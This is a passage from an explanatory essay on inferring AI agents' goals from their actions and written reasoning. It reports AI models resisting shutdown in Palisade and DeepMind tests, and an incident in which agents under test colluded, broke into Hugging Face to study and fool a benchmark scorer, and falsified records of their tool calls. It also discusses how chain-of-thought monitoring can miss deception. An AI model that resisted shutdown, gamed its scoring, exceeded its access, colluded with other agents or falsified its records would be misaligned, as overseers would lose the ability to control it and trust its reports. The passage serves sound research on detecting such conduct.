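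They could agree on that and still disagree about the danger. Staying on is useful for almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown only as a means might do so in many situations. But if developers can stop the resistance with a clear instruction, they have a kind of control they might lack over a model that valued survival for itself. How reassuring this is depends on whether such instructions keep working in new situations, and Palisade's results show that they don't always work even in a simple one.

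Gemini may also not have taken the shutdown seriously. When it had no advance warning, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. When it had been told to allow a shutdown, it failed less often, but the share rose to 89% of those failures. A model that thinks the shutdown is a puzzle to solve isn't deciding whether to allow a real one, even if an observer thinks it is.

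### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

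Each agent was taking a test called ExploitGym, in which it had to obtain a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. During the test, agents broke into another company. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, though an observer who heard about it would probably guess that the agents wanted the answers.

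Their strongest evidence is that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents already had a way to work out the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had got the flag. They hoped to learn more about this check from records of other runs at Hugging Face. Many were confident that their own tasks were impossible, so they had little use for somebody else's legitimate solution. The attack also grew out of joint projects for deceiving the scorer, which had already taken up much of the agents' effort.

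The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI had included the check in the scorer, when they could have passed with the flags they had. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents knew it too, would have found the attack pointless. She has to know what the agents believed before she can infer what they wanted.

A single agent's trace could also be misleading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, for example by trying to take down the program they were supposed to be working on. They were running experiments as part of the joint work, but to someone who read only one such agent's trace, it would seem to be sabotaging itself. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent.

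Some of the agents may not have shared the coordinator's aim. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help one another. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, so some may have treated the requests as instructions. Those agents would resemble the second man at Anscombe's pump, who says he is only doing his job.

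The agents sought to understand the scorer in order to get a passing score, so the goal the investigators found was an intermediate one. The finding doesn't settle whether the agents wanted to pass for its own sake or because someone had told them to. It is still useful, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have removed this reason for the attack.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that they had to rely on AI agents to read them. They found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Agents had falsified some of their recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The finding about motive fits several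 kinds of evidence, but nobody has confirmed it by changing the agents' situation and running them again. The investigators couldn't do that with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Checking an agent's written reasons

An agent's written reasoning is somewhat like the woodcutter's answer when someone asks what he is doing, except that the agent writes it while working, without being asked. Smith and colleagues think researchers can use it to detect deception in current models, because these models generally struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in changing their written reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it.

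But the reasoning can leave out what influenced the agent, as the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings did. Smith and colleagues note that it isn't always faithful in this sense, and that a researcher who relies on it will count any deception the model doesn't write down as honesty. A statement like "I will mislead the user" is good evidence of a model's intention, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty. They expect the problem to get worse if models learn to do more without writing, put their reasoning into code, or stop reasoning in ordinary language.

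An observer can test a model's stated reason by changing the situation. When Gemini failed to comply with the shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. The DeepMind researchers then asked it to shut down after the task, and the resistance disappeared. That result is much better evidence than the written reason alone. As with the hotel robot, researchers can often restart an AI agent with the same instructions and change one detail. They can also examine its internal workings, though Arghal and colleagues' probes show that reading information inside a model is far from proving that the information guides what the model does.

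An engineer could use the same approach with the agent that corrected the basket total. Suppose she replaces the test with a faulty one that expects three £4 items to cost £11, and runs the agent fifty times. In every run it writes that it wants customers to pay the right price, but in forty it changes the code to give £11. She may conclude that the agent aims to pass the test and that its written reason is false. But it may instead have believed the test was correct and assumed the shop was offering £1 off.
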